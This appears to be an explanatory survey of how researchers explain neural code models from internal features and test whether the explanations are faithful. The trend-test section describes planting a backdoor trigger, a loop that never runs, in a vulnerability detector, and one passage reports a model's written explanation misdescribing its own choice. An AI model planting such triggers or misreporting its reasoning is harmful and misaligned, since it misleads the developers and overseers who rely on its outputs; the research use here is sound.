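# Explaining neural code models from their internal features, and how reliable the explanations are

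## Neural code models and the internal features that can be read

A neural code model is a deep network trained on source code to generate, complete, summarise or classify programs. Coding assistants use these models, as do many tools that search software for bugs and security holes. The models produce a code completion or a label such as "defective" without an explanation, and the calculation behind each output involves millions or billions of learned numbers.

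Researchers try to explain a model's output by measuring what happens inside the network. For example, they record how strongly the network draws on one word of a program when it processes another, or they train a second, smaller model to find out what a layer has computed about a variable. Such a measurement may describe the calculation that produced the output, or only something that accompanies that calculation. Faithfulness is the field's term for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's computation. It is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds the explanation.

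### How a transformer handles a short function

Nearly all current code models are transformers, a type of network that treats a text as a row of small units and lets each unit draw on the others. The following Python function computes an average:

```python
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)
```

Suppose a model is given the text up to and including the division sign and has to continue it. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and white space. Tokenisers differ in detail, but if one treats a line break and the indentation after it as a single token, the model receives 17 tokens here.

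For each token the model looks up an embedding, a vector of numbers that it learned in training, and combines it with information about the token's position. The result is the token's first hidden state. Every layer then adds to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update, leaving out some technical steps, as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

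where h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, a(i, l) is the contribution of the layer's attention part, and f(i, l) is the contribution of its feed-forward part. The running sum has the name residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which the parts of the network communicate across layers and positions. This is why so many explanation methods start from hidden states: whatever an early layer passes to a later one must be in there, though not necessarily in a form that anyone can read.

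Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors from every token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update the division sign, a head compares that token's query q(i) with the key k(j) of every token up to and including the division sign itself. It then turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

w(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d) / Σₘ exp(q(i)·k(m) / √d)

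Here d is the length of the key vectors, and m runs over the same tokens as j. The head sums the value vectors using these weights and writes the result into the hidden state of the division sign. Queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the information comes from, and values determine what information is passed on. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) sets out this distinction in matrix form. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each would produce 1,024 tables of weights for this one function. After attention, the feed-forward part of the layer transforms each position separately.

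After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the division sign by a final matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. In this example, `len` should get most of the probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Models that classify code, such as CodeBERT, usually let each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, and end in a small classifier that outputs, for instance, the probability of a defect.

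### Syntax trees, data flow and older networks

A transformer receives `mean` as a flat row of tokens. Programs have more structure than that, and ordinary programming tools can extract it exactly. A parser turns the function into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts nest:

```
function mean
├─ parameter xs
├─ assign
│  ├─ total
│  └─ call sum
│     └─ xs
└─ return
   └─ divide
      ├─ total
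      └─ call len
         └─ xs
```

Data flow describes which variables get their values from which other variables. In `mean`, the `total` in the last line gets its value from the assignment in the line above, and that value depends on the parameter `xs`.

Earlier networks for finding bugs handled this structure in other ways. A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and updates a single state with each one, so information about the first line must persist through every later update to reach the end. A convolutional network slides a short window along the text. A graph network takes the structure as its input, with statements or variables as nodes and relations such as data flow as edges, and updates each node's vector using those of its neighbours.

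Researchers can find different evidence in each of these designs. Haji Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, describe a study that traced a convolutional network's output back to the phrases in code comments that had decided it. They also describe SIVAND, a method that deletes parts of a program as long as the prediction stays the same. From what remained, its developers concluded that recurrent networks rely on local information, while transformers can use information from across the program. For a transformer, then, the open question is whether it has learned in training to represent the syntax tree and data flow, which it was not given.

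### What a researcher can measure

While a transformer processes `mean`, a researcher can record or construct several kinds of internal feature.

- Attention weights show how much each token draws on the others. If the second `total` puts a large weight on the first, a researcher would hope to read data flow from it. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) uses the weights in a similar spirit, following attention from test markers to the tokens of a function in order to explain why models write better code when the tests stand inline.
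- Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. A large gradient of the probability of `len` with respect to the embedding of `total` gives `total` a high attribution, which is a score for how much that part of the input contributed.
- The hidden state at `total` is a vector, typically with hundreds or thousands of entries. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from it whether the variable holds a number or how deep it sits in the syntax tree. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the vector; whether the model uses it is another matter.
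- A neuron is a single unit of the network, often one in a feed-forward part. The hope is to find one that responds to something a programmer would recognise, such as a call to a built-in function.
- A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states that stands for one property. `mean` crashes on an empty list, because it then divides by zero, and a direction that separated code with such a flaw from sound code would be useful to a reviewer. Researchers test a direction by adding it to the hidden states during generation (steering) or by removing it (ablation).
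- Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one concept.
- A circuit is a small set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour, for example closing the bracket after `len(xs`. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examines the mechanisms behind errors of exactly this kind.

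*CodeCircuit* (2026) tests the hypothesis that researchers can tell whether generated code is correct from the model's internal computation, without running the program. The tests cover Python, Java and C++.

### Post-hoc explanations and readable models

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output made after training, for a model that was not built to be readable. Cao, Sun and colleagues, in *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for ML/DL-based Software Engineering*, contrast it with ante-hoc explanation, which comes from the model's own design. Their example of a readable design is a decision tree that predicts whether a closed bug report will be reopened. One path predicts that it will if the bug took more than 13.9 days to fix and its last status was "Resolved Fixed". Anyone can follow this path, and the explanation is faithful because the path is the model's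 actual computation.

Readable models like this tree are usually less accurate on complicated data. The tree uses a few quantities that people chose and measured beforehand, such as the number of days, and no tree of readable size writes Python functions. Making a model smaller also doesn't always make it more readable. *Explainable Software Analytics* (Dam, Tran and Ghose, 2018) cites experiments in which 100 non-expert users found larger decision trees and rule lists easier to understand.

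Large networks must therefore be explained with post-hoc methods. Cao and colleagues describe one for graph networks that detect vulnerabilities. It trims the program's graph to a minimal set of statements on which the network still gives the same answer. Dam and colleagues had already warned of a weakness in post-hoc explanation, which is that a verbal explanation produced alongside a prediction may not reflect how the model works internally.

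### Why software engineers want explanations

The oldest reason for explaining code models is to locate defects. A developer whose tool flags a source file as defective still has to find the defect, and Dam and colleagues argued that the flag alone is often not enough. Some of the work that Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues reviewed used explanations to narrow a warning about a whole file to particular lines or tokens.

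Generated code has put more pressure on code review. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), AI-assisted writing has raised the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) beyond what human reviewers can handle, and developers report fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests at one company waited longer for review, and that the company kept pace through AI review and automatic approval rather than faster human review. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, which suggests that quality did not collapse, though reversals are a coarse measure. Where nobody reads every change, a reliable signal of which changes need a human reader would be very useful.

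Developers also have to decide how far to trust their tools. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and only 33% trusted it.

Explanations change how much people trust an AI, but that is not enough to recommend them. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real code changes with an AI recommendation to accept or reject them. Some recommendations came alone, some with review comments, and some with comments plus inline explanations that highlighted the code said to have influenced the decision. Trust was highest, at 3.99 out of 5, when participants saw both comments and inline explanations. Agreement with the AI was highest, at 89.22%, when they saw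 only comments. The researchers suggest that fuller explanations may prompt people to question the recommendation more.

The highlights in this study came from a second prompt, which asked a language model to explain the review it had already written and to mark the relevant code. They did not come from attention weights, gradients or anything else inside the model. The participants' trust therefore rose in response to explanations that nobody had shown to reflect how the model produced the review.

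### Why code suits this research

Much of what a researcher might look for in a code model has a definite answer, whereas people often disagree about what a sentence of ordinary prose means or whether a summary is right. A parser gives the syntax tree of `mean`, and a type checker can determine which operations are legal on `total` once the programmer has declared the type of `xs`. A test shows that `mean([2, 4])` returns 3 and that `mean([])` fails.

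*PyMETA* (2026) applies this to student programs. Python reports errors in a fixed order. A syntax error stops the program before anything runs, an exception such as a type error stops it midway, and a logic error shows only in the wrong output of a program that finishes. *PyMETA* compared models' explanations with what the interpreter does and found two recurring mistakes. Models diagnosed logic errors in code that could not run, and syntax errors in valid code that looked odd, for instance because a space was missing after `return`.

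Researchers do not always use the ground truth that code offers. *CodeCircuit* used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to label code line by line, so its reference answers are a model's predictions.

Even with better labels, the parser and the interpreter supply facts only about the program, not about why the model produced its output. If an explanation highlights the line of `mean` that divides by zero, a test can confirm that the line is faulty, but not that the model flagged the function because of it.

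### What the systematic reviews found

Cao and colleagues published the largest of these reviews in *ACM Computing Surveys* in October 2025. It covers 108 studies from 2012 to 2024 on 23 software engineering tasks. Three tasks account for 45 of the studies: predicting defects (19), detecting vulnerabilities (14) and detecting malware or anomalies (12). All three typically produce a yes-or-no answer, which is easier to explain than a generated program. Seven studies cover program synthesis, the task closest to today's coding assistants.

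About 34% of the studies apply explanation tools from elsewhere in machine learning without modifying them. The best known are LIME, which varies the input at random and fits a simple model to the changes in output, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the parts of the input. Neither needs access to the network's internals. About 23% of the studies use readable models, about 20% use methods that draw on expert knowledge, and only about 10% use attention. A narrower review of 32 studies, *A systematic review of explainable AI methods for transformers in software engineering* (2024), found the most empirical support for SHAP.

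An earlier review by Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues, whose search ended in 2022, found only 24 studies, 11 of them on defect prediction. Fifteen models were explainable by design, and nine needed post-hoc methods. The review listed vulnerability detection among the tasks that explanation research had not yet covered. Some of the growth since then is probably due to the wider search by Cao and colleagues, but the field has clearly moved towards harder tasks and less readable models.

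Evaluation of these explanations is often limited. In 34 of the 108 studies, researchers judged their explanations only qualitatively, through examples or user studies. They used only quantitative measures in 26 studies and both kinds of evaluation in 17. The review lists no evaluation strategy for the remaining 31. In 59.3% of the studies, the researchers did not compare their method with any baseline.

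The quantitative measures mostly assess properties other than faithfulness to the model. Cao and colleagues list the main metrics that at least two studies share, sorted by the property they measure. Eight studies appear under faithfulness and 20 under agreement with prior knowledge, such as known vulnerable lines or reference descriptions. No study appears under both. Eight is a minimum, since the list leaves out rarer metrics and the review mentions two further studies that measured fidelity (faithfulness). Some of the metrics listed under faithfulness measure it only indirectly. Rank-biased overlap, for example, compares the rankings that different explanation methods produce, and two methods can agree closely while both misdescribe the model.

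## What makes an explanation faithful and how this is tested

Faithfulness is easier to define than to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing it with plausibility, because an explanation can have either property without the other. Take this version of the averaging function:

```python
def mean(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
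        total += x
    return total / len(xs)
```

Suppose a detector gives the function a 90% probability of being defective, and an explanation highlights `/ len(xs)`. The function does crash on an empty list, so most programmers would accept the explanation. But suppose the detector had learned to rely on the variable name `total`, because most functions in the training data that used it happened to be defective. Renaming `total` to `s` would then change the verdict, while adding a check for the empty list would not. The explanation identifies a real bug, but not the reason for the model's prediction. A developer who believed it would expect the detector to catch other divisions by zero, but the detector would miss them wherever the variable had a different name.

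### Why people cannot judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them, and for the same reason nobody can write reference answers. Known faulty lines cannot serve as reference answers either, because the explanation of a wrong prediction should show what caused the error. Line coverage, the share of known faulty lines that an explanation highlights, therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

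Usefulness is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model decides.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested whether explanations that match human ones are also more faithful. It used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which people marked the words that justify each label. For three language models, it measured the correlation between an explanation's faithfulness test result and the overlap between its highlighted words and the marked ones. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but not a strong one.

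Many practitioners still check explanations against what experts expect. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Of 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. A language model counted these claims without assessing whether the evaluations were sound.

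Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies the model, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs, and by a yes-or-no standard one such input is enough to make the method unfaithful. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or region of inputs. For example, a method might be good enough for short Python functions but useless for long C files.

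### Deleting tokens and keeping tokens

The most common tests treat a highlight as a prediction about what happens when the input changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English text datasets, defined two measures:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Here x is the input, r is the set of highlighted tokens, and p is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. If the model needed the highlighted tokens, removing them should lower the probability, so high comprehensiveness is good. If those tokens were enough for the prediction, keeping only them should preserve the probability, so low sufficiency is good.

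Suppose a second detector also gives `mean` a probability of 0.90, but nobody knows what it relies on. The table compares two explanations, using invented numbers.

| Highlighted tokens | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/ len(xs)` | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| `total`, all three times | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

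`total` does better on comprehensiveness, while the division does better on sufficiency. This may be because the detector responds to several clues, any one of which is enough. The division would then be enough on its own, but deleting it would change little because the other clues remain.

Another possible reason is that the deletion broke the program. Without `total`, the function contains `= 0` and `return / len(xs)`, which are invalid Python. The detector was probably trained on very little code like this, so its output may have fallen to 0.50 because the syntax was invalid. Deleting `/ len(xs)` leaves valid code, so comparing the two results is not a fair test of the explanations.

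For methods that score every token, such as attention or gradients, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the drops in the model's predicted probability. They also report results for random scores as a baseline. On movie reviews, attention matched the passages that people had marked better than LIME did, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). On a fact-checking dataset, comprehensiveness was 0.037 for attention, 0.034 for random scores and 0.212 for LIME. The models were small by today's standards, and none of the data was code.

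On code, deleting random tokens can even lower a model's score more than deleting the tokens an explanation ranks highest. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a vulnerable piece of C++. Deleting the 20% of tokens that plain gradients ranked highest lowered the detector's score by 72.33%. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, chose very different tokens, yet deleting those lowered the score by almost the same amount, 72.39%. Deleting 20% of the tokens at random lowered it by 88.13%.

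He and colleagues call this random dominance and suspect that the damaged inputs cause it. They checked this on small photographs, using a separate program that detects inputs unlike the training data. It flagged 10.15% of the original pictures, 64.24% of those with their important parts removed and 99.99% of those with only the important parts kept.

Basu and Chakraborty keep the deletions but compare every explanation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. They measure how much of the prediction survives when the model sees only the chosen tokens:

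retention = (p(r alone) − p(empty input)) / (p(x) − p(empty input))

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 when the model is given only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 when it is given no words. The two words account for 0.22 of the 0.28 increase from 0.50, so retention is 79%. If this is higher than the retention for 46 of the 50 random sets, the explanation has a win rate of 92%.

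The deletion test covered 56 combinations of language model, English dataset and attribution method. In 18 of them the win rate was below 50%, so the explanations did worse than random tokens. Most of the 18 used gradients, which often put the highest scores on words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Raw comprehensiveness would have hidden some failures of this kind. In a further experiment on step-by-step explanations, the raw score and the random comparison led to different conclusions in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable.

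### Trend-based tests

He and colleagues replaced deletion with gradual changes whose effect on the model they could record. They then checked whether the explanations changed in step. There are three versions:

- *Evolving model with a backdoor.* The researchers continue training a finished model on data in which a planted pattern, the trigger, always comes with one chosen label. They save copies along the way. As the model learns to give that label whenever the trigger is present, a faithful method should highlight more and more of the trigger.
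- *Partial trigger.* The backdoored model stays fixed, and the researchers insert between 10% and 100% of the trigger into an input. The highlighted share of the trigger should rise with the probability of the chosen label.
- *Evolving model.* This version needs no trigger. The researchers save copies during ordinary training and compare how much the training error changes between copies with how much the highlights change. Both should settle down together.

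Each score is the correlation between the two curves. For the vulnerability detector, a recurrent network, the trigger was a loop that never runs, which looks like code but doesn't change the program's behaviour. The backdoor worked on 98.54% of the inputs that contained this loop.

Integrated gradients did best of the ten methods on this detector, with an average correlation of 0.45 over the three tests. It had reached 0.82 on movie reviews. A variant that also averages over noisy copies of the input came second on the detector, with 0.30. On the scale that He and colleagues use, a correlation above 0.3 is small and one above 0.5 is moderate, so even the best method was only weakly faithful to the code model.

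They also tried the tests on an image classifier with a known flaw. In its training pictures, aeroplanes always appeared in front of a coast and cats in a bedroom. The classifier was right on 90.10% of backgrounds shown alone but only 58.45% of animals and aeroplanes shown alone, so it relied on the background. The noise-averaging variant beat integrated gradients in the trend tests, and its highlights also matched the background much better (a similarity of 0.81 against 0.25). This is good evidence for the tests, though it comes from one model and two methods.

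Trend tests take more work than deletion because researchers have to save or retrain models, and someone who has only the finished model cannot run all of them. The trigger is also easy to find, because He et al. chose patterns that a model learns readily. A method that finds a fixed loop may still miss a vulnerability that depends on how the size of a buffer relates to a variable ten lines earlier.

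### Scrambling the weights and the labels

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights with random values layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the explanation after each step. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels.

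Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same picture no matter how many layers were random. Its pictures looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. The equivalent for code would be a method that always highlights function calls. Its highlighting of `mean` would look sensible whatever the model's weights were.

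After Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of layers, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, but its signed scores had lost their correlation with the original ones almost as soon as the scrambling began. Whether the method passes therefore depends on whether the comparison includes the sign of the scores or only their size.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome also depends on the task. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a saliency method may highlight the digit even when the network is untrained, so similar maps for the trained and untrained networks are not evidence against the method. When they trained a network to recognise whether the lower half of a digit was missing, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. A short function with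 a single suspicious call could cause the same problem as the lone digit.

Passing the test also proves little. A method that turned the weights into random noise would pass, since different weights would give different noise. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that, when the tasks are chosen carefully, the test is too weak to tell existing methods apart.

### Interventions inside the network

Deletion tests only compare inputs with outputs, so testing a claim about an internal feature requires changing that feature. Suppose a researcher has found a direction in the hidden states that separates functions that check for empty lists from functions that don't. To test whether the detector uses this direction, the researcher runs it on `mean` and shifts the hidden state along the direction to where it would be if `mean` had the check. If the detector relies on the direction, the predicted probability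 of a defect should fall.

The researcher then makes a shift of the same size in random directions. Any large disturbance can change an output, so the result supports the explanation only if the chosen direction has a clearly greater effect than the random ones. Probes and sparse autoencoders also need random controls, because a probe can learn meaningless labels and a dictionary of random features can look interpretable.

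Interventions share some of the weaknesses of deletion. Editing a hidden state may produce one that no real program would, just as deletion can leave code that does not parse. The network may also have a second route to the same output, so removing a feature it normally uses can leave the output unchanged.

A written explanation based on a feature can still be bad when an intervention on that feature succeeds. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), swapping hidden states in a model that explains code had an influence score of 0.978, compared with roughly zero in a control with random labels, but the researchers found the explanations unusable when they read them.

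### Predicting the model's behaviour on nearby inputs

An explanation of how a model decides should also help an observer predict its decisions. For the first detector above, an observer who believed the division-by-zero explanation would expect adding a check for empty lists to change the verdict and renaming a variable not to. Both predictions would fail, so the observer could tell that the explanation was unfaithful without looking inside the model.

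Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a measure. A second model, the predictor, sees an input, the first model's answer and a slightly different input, and guesses the answer to the latter. It does so once without the explanation and once with it:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. A negative gain means that the explanation made the predictor less accurate.

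Mayne and colleagues tested the written explanations of 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2025, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, but between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

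The result depends heavily on the choice of nearby inputs. Changing a single feature may test too little, and random edits produce unnatural inputs (for code, usually syntax errors). If the new input is too different, the predictor needs information about the model that no explanation of the first answer would contain. Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed in at most two features.

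A more basic limit is that an explanation can correctly predict a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model computes them. For example, insertion sort and merge sort return the same list, so an explanation that described one would predict every output of the other. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests nevertheless rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

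### Stability and agreement between methods

Stability tests rest on a similar assumption, that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs reaches them in similar ways. Code suits these tests because a programmer can rename variables or reorder independent statements without changing what the program does. If the detector's output stays the same after such an edit but the explanation highlights different lines, something is probably wrong with the explanation. But the detector may have switched from one clue to another, in which case a faithful explanation should change.

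Stability is also easy to achieve without faithfulness. For example, an explanation that always highlights the first line never changes. In experiments by He and colleagues on small photographs, LIME and Anchor (which has a formal guarantee of stability) gave stable explanations but did relatively poorly in the trend tests.

Comparing several methods has a similar problem. He and colleagues explained one vulnerability warning with three methods and compared the contribution scores for `wcscpy`, a C function that copies text without checking its length. One method gave it a positive score, another a negative score, and the third a score near zero. A developer can tell from this disagreement that the explanations need checking, but not which ones to discard. Even if all three had agreed, they might have shared a flaw.

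### Why the tests disagree

All of these tests are proxies for comparing an explanation with the model's reasoning itself. Researchers can record every number the network computes, but an explanation is a much shorter description in human terms, and there is no agreed description of that kind to check it against. Sun (2026) concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single metric is enough for all kinds of explanation and application, because researchers measure quality differently across them. Planted triggers and backgrounds come closest to providing a known answer, because researchers created the model's dependence on them.

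Proxies for faithfulness often conflict. *ICE* includes a second version of its test that replaces the unimportant words with words from other examples instead of deleting them. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, this lowered attention's win rate from 86.4% to 42.6%, so an explanation that had been rated faithful now scored worse than random. The change moved 5 of 28 attention results across the threshold for positive evidence. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that two faithfulness metrics, applied to written explanations on a question-answering dataset, disagreed on 48% of the items on average.

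Researchers have begun to test the metrics used to measure faithfulness. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) measures how often a metric rates a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. According to Basu and Chakraborty, no single metric worked on all of the paper's tasks.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of the disagreement among these criteria would remain even if every measurement were perfect. They rewrote eight criteria in a common form and found that they differ in the altered inputs they use, the response they count as favourable and the way they combine results. They also proved that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can give opposite rankings of the same two explanations. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in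 output predicted by the attribution scores and the actual change.

A highlight is ambiguous. Highlighting `/ len(xs)` could mean that the verdict would change without the division, or that the division alone is enough for the verdict. Shanklin and colleagues want the choice of which claim to test to depend on how the explanation will be used. A developer deciding what to change in a flagged function needs to know what the verdict depends on, so comprehensiveness is the closer measure. Sufficiency matters more for a reviewer who will read only the highlighted lines, because those lines need to be enough for the verdict.

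## Attention maps compared with syntax and with programmers' attention

Attention weights are the easiest internal feature to turn into an explanation, because the model already computes one for every pair of tokens. In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) concluded that attention weights in code models align strongly with the syntax tree. They studied CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which each have 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The models have nearly the same design, but GraphCodeBERT's training also used data flow. If they are right, researchers could use an attention map to see which parts of a program the model treats as belonging together.

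### How researchers score attention against the tree

An attention head's weights for a program form a square table, with a row and a column for every token. To compare the table with a syntax tree, researchers turn it into a graph. If a name is split into several tokens, they first average those tokens' weights so that the name has one row and one column. They then draw an edge from one token to another wherever the weight exceeds a chosen threshold, no matter by how much.

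The tree supplies the reference graph. Wan and colleagues treated two tokens as related if they have the same parent in the tree. In the version of `mean` with a loop, the tokens of `for x in xs:` all hang from one node, so each of the five is related to the other four. The score of a head is its precision:

precision = attention edges between related tokens / all attention edges

Wan and colleagues took their threshold of 0.3 from a study of protein models and left studying its effect to future work. They used 5,000 code snippets and ignored heads with fewer than 100 edges. The best head in CodeBERT, in layer 11, had a precision of 67.25%, and the best in GraphCodeBERT, in layer 12, had a precision of 59%. They concluded that deeper layers follow the syntax most closely.

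Each figure is for the best of 144 heads. Wan and colleagues did not report how often two randomly chosen tokens have the same parent, so it is hard to tell how far above chance 67.25% is.

A second experiment did have baselines and needed no threshold. Wan and colleagues compared the attention rows of neighbouring tokens, split the program where two neighbours differed most, and repeated this within each part until they had a complete tree. CodeBERT's best score was 45.4 and GraphCodeBERT's was 51.3, where 100 is a perfect match with the real tree. Random trees scored 16.9, and trees that always branch to the right scored 26.4. Attention rows also gave better trees than hidden states. This is decent evidence that the attention weights contain information about syntax, although the scores are for the best combination of layer, head and distance measure.

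### High precision with low recall

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, repeated the comparison on 3,000 Python programs with models of 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They argued that precision covers only the pairs connected by a head's attention edges and leaves out related pairs without an edge. They therefore added recall, the share of all related pairs that have an attention edge.

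The line `for x in xs:` shows the difference. Its five tokens have 20 relations, counting each direction separately. Suppose every token in head A puts nearly all its weight on the next token, so the colon points to `total` on the following line. Head B spreads its weight more widely, so its edges appear only at a lower threshold. The numbers are invented. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

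| Head | Threshold | Edges | Correct edges | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20% | 0.32 |
| B | 0.05 | 16 | 8 | 50% | 40% | 0.44 |

An attention head that only points to the next token can match syntax with high precision, because the next token in code usually belongs to the same construct. High precision alone is therefore not good evidence that attention follows syntax. In layer 9 of CodeBERT, Anand and colleagues found that the head with the best precision mostly attended to the next token, while the head with the best F-score also linked tokens further apart.

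However, next-token attention may not explain Wan and colleagues' 67.25%. They say in a footnote that they did not count neighbouring tokens as related, and under that rule head A would have no correct edges. They also measured how much each head's weights vary from program to program, which separates heads that respond to content from heads that respond only to position, and their best head responded to content. The objection about recall applies to their result either way.

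The threshold of 0.3 discards more than 99.5% of all attention values. In the five models for which Anand and colleagues give a breakdown, between 0.08% and 0.22% of the values exceed it. This is partly because the weights in a row add up to one, so few of them can be large. Even if every token in a 300-token program put more than 0.3 of its attention on one other token, only 0.33% of the head's values would exceed the threshold. This also limits recall, because no token can have more than three edges at 0.3, however many relatives it has in the tree.

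Anand and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and found that 0.05 gave the highest F-score for most heads. At that threshold, attention recovered about 30 to 40% of syntactic relations and about half of data-flow relations. The choice of threshold also changed the conclusion about depth. In models like CodeBERT, the deeper layers recovered fewer relations, whereas Wan and colleagues had found their best heads there.

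Anand and colleagues infer that attention fails to encode most relations in a program. Their recall figures support this less strongly than they appear to, because each describes only the head with the best F-score in its layer. Twelve heads could each encode different relations, so that each had low recall even if together they covered the whole tree.

Anand and colleagues found that attention linked keywords and operators with each other, and names with each other, but much less often a keyword with a name. In one example, `if` attended to `is` but not to `ignore`, the variable whose value the condition tests. To measure this, they counted how many edges they would have to add or delete to turn the attention graph into the syntax graph. The number of edits per token rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2 when they included relations between names and syntax tokens. Each such relation that attention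 already contained would have lowered the number of edits by one, and each missing one would have raised it by one, so more than half were missing, though not necessarily all.

Attention in larger models did not match the syntax tree more closely. CodeGen, with 3.7 billion parameters, had hardly any of the relations in its deeper layers. CodeRL, which was trained further with feedback from test cases, writes better code than the model it came from, but its attention was no closer to the tree. Anand and colleagues, who report similar gaps in hidden states, suspect that large models rely on shortcuts and memorised code. Attention weights may also be a poor measure of the syntactic information these models encode. In either case, attention that resembles the tree cannot explain why the better models write better code.

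### What the weights multiply

An attention weight is only one factor in what a token contributes. The head multiplies the weight by a transformed version of the token's hidden state, and if that vector is short, a large weight adds little. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, write the output of an attention layer for token i as

output(i) = Σ over heads and tokens j of α(i, j) · f(x(j))

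where α(i, j) is the attention weight, x(j) is the hidden state of token j, and f is the transformation that the head applies to it. The size of a token's contribution is then the length of α·f(x). For example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. A map of the weights alone would give the wrong order.

Saad and Sharma found many such cases in CodeBERT. The markers added at the start and end of the input had the highest average attention weights but contributed less than names or punctuation did. Their explanation is that a head's weights must add up to one, so the head puts its weight on the markers when nothing else in the input is relevant.

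In most layers, the lengths of the contributions also matched syntax better than the weights did. In layer 2, the best head's agreement with the Python syntax tree was 83.4% for contributions and 54.8% for weights. In layer 4, the figures were 76.7% and 38.8%. The weights did slightly better in a few layers, such as layer 3 (34% against 27.9%).

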